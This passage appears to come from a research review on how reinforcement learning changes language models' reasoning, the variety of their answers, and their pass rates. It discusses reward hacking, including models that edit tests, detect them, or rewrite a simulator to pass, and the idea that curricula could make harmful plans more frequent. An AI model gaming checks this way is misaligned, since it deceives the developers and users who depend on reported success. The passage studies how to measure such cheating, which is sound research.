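| Trained with reinforcement learning | 19.8% | 61.4% |
| Hybrid | 19.0% | 67.5% |

The first two rows show the base model catching up, as Yue and colleagues found. The hybrid's lead over the trained model is statistically significant, but its lead over the base model is not. An 8-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern, with 68.3%, 66.8% and 72.5% in the last column. The hybrid kept nearly all of the gain in accuracy and more of the variety, so much of the loss of variety was evidently unnecessary for that gain.

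Variety in style also fell much further than variety in substance. Across 16 answers to a problem, the average number of different openings fell from 15.6 for the base model to 3.2 for the trained model, while the number of different final answers fell only from 9.4 to 8.0. Some of that smaller fall must come from the trained model being right more often. Comparing only openings would therefore greatly overstate the loss of variety in substance.

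*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training on a planned sequence of problems can create reasoning the base model lacked, which is a stronger claim than Zhang and colleagues make. A sequence could help because ordinary training rarely produces a correct answer to reinforce on the hardest problems. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, a group of 16 samples has a 0.16% chance of containing a success. Practice on easier problems may raise that rate enough for training on the hard ones to work. Cheng and colleagues saw multi-attempt success rise on BoxNet, which also suggests that Yue and colleagues' result does not hold everywhere.

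Harmful behaviour could become common in the same way. A plan that is initially too rare for any single stage of training to find might become more frequent after a model is rewarded for milder versions of it.

### Passing the check without doing the work

Nearly all of these studies count an answer as a success if it earns the reward, so they cannot distinguish better reasoning from reward hacking. In the running example, the harmful plan would count as a success with a pass mark of 1.

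Yue and colleagues made one of the few direct checks of whether models' correct answers come from sound reasoning. A program that compares final answers also rewards lucky guesses, so they read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models could solve. On a set of school arithmetic problems, the base model had solved 25 such questions, and at least one of its answers had sound reasoning for 24 of them. The trained model did so for 23 out of 25. On the harder AIME problems, the base model did so for five out of six, after the researchers set aside one ambiguous case, and the trained model for four out of six.

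These counts show no sign that training filled the models' answers with lucky guesses, but they would not reveal a moderate increase, because a question passes if just one answer to it has sound reasoning, even if all the other correct answers were guesses. The samples are also very small. Mathematics also leaves little room for cheating, because a model cannot change the answer the program checks for.

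Programming leaves more room for cheating. Yue and colleagues point out that guessing is very unlikely to pass every test of a program, which makes tests a good measure of ability. But a model that can edit the tests, or write code that recognises them, can pass without solving the problem. The power-grid agent imagined by Marklund and colleagues passed its tests by rewriting the simulator. A higher pass rate on such tasks could therefore reflect more skill, more cheating or both.

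The choice of penalty may affect which of these happens. *SAGE* keeps a penalty on the grounds that removing it can let a model exploit flaws in the reward. To recover lost variety, it instead changes the reference distribution, using signals such as the model's uncertainty to leave more room for less common reasoning.

### Separating the effect of reinforcement learning from everything else

A trained model can cheat often even if training did not favour cheating. Suppose a base model completes only 2% of a set of programming tasks, 1.9% honestly and 0.1% by cheating. After training it completes all of them, 95% honestly and 5% by cheating. Cheating has become 50 times more common, but the ratio of cheating to honest success is still 1 to 19. Conditioning the base model on success would produce the same result. If the trained model instead cheated on 30% of the tasks and completed 70% honestly,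 the ratio would be about eight times higher, which would be evidence that the reward or the training process had favoured cheating.

To tell these cases apart, researchers need both models' results on the same tasks, with honest and dishonest successes counted separately. They seldom have this for deployed models. Byrnes cites users' reports that reasoning models cheat more than earlier ones, but the two groups differ in their training text, size and instructions as well as in their reinforcement learning. The link to reinforcement learning is plausible but partly inferred.

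Even when a base model is available, comparing the fine-tuned model with it can mislead. A base model that follows instructions as poorly as GPT-4-Base seemed to in the wargame may cheat less because it does not understand the task well enough to cheat. Using a model that has already learned to follow instructions as the baseline, as Yue and colleagues did for programming, reduces this problem but leaves out whatever the instruction training changed.

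Zhang and colleagues could trace a gain in accuracy to particular choices because they had trained one model directly from the other and could run both at every token. The same method could test whether reinforcement learning causes cheating. If using a few of the trained model's choices made a base model cheat on tasks it otherwise attempted honestly, that would be much stronger evidence than a comparison between two products.
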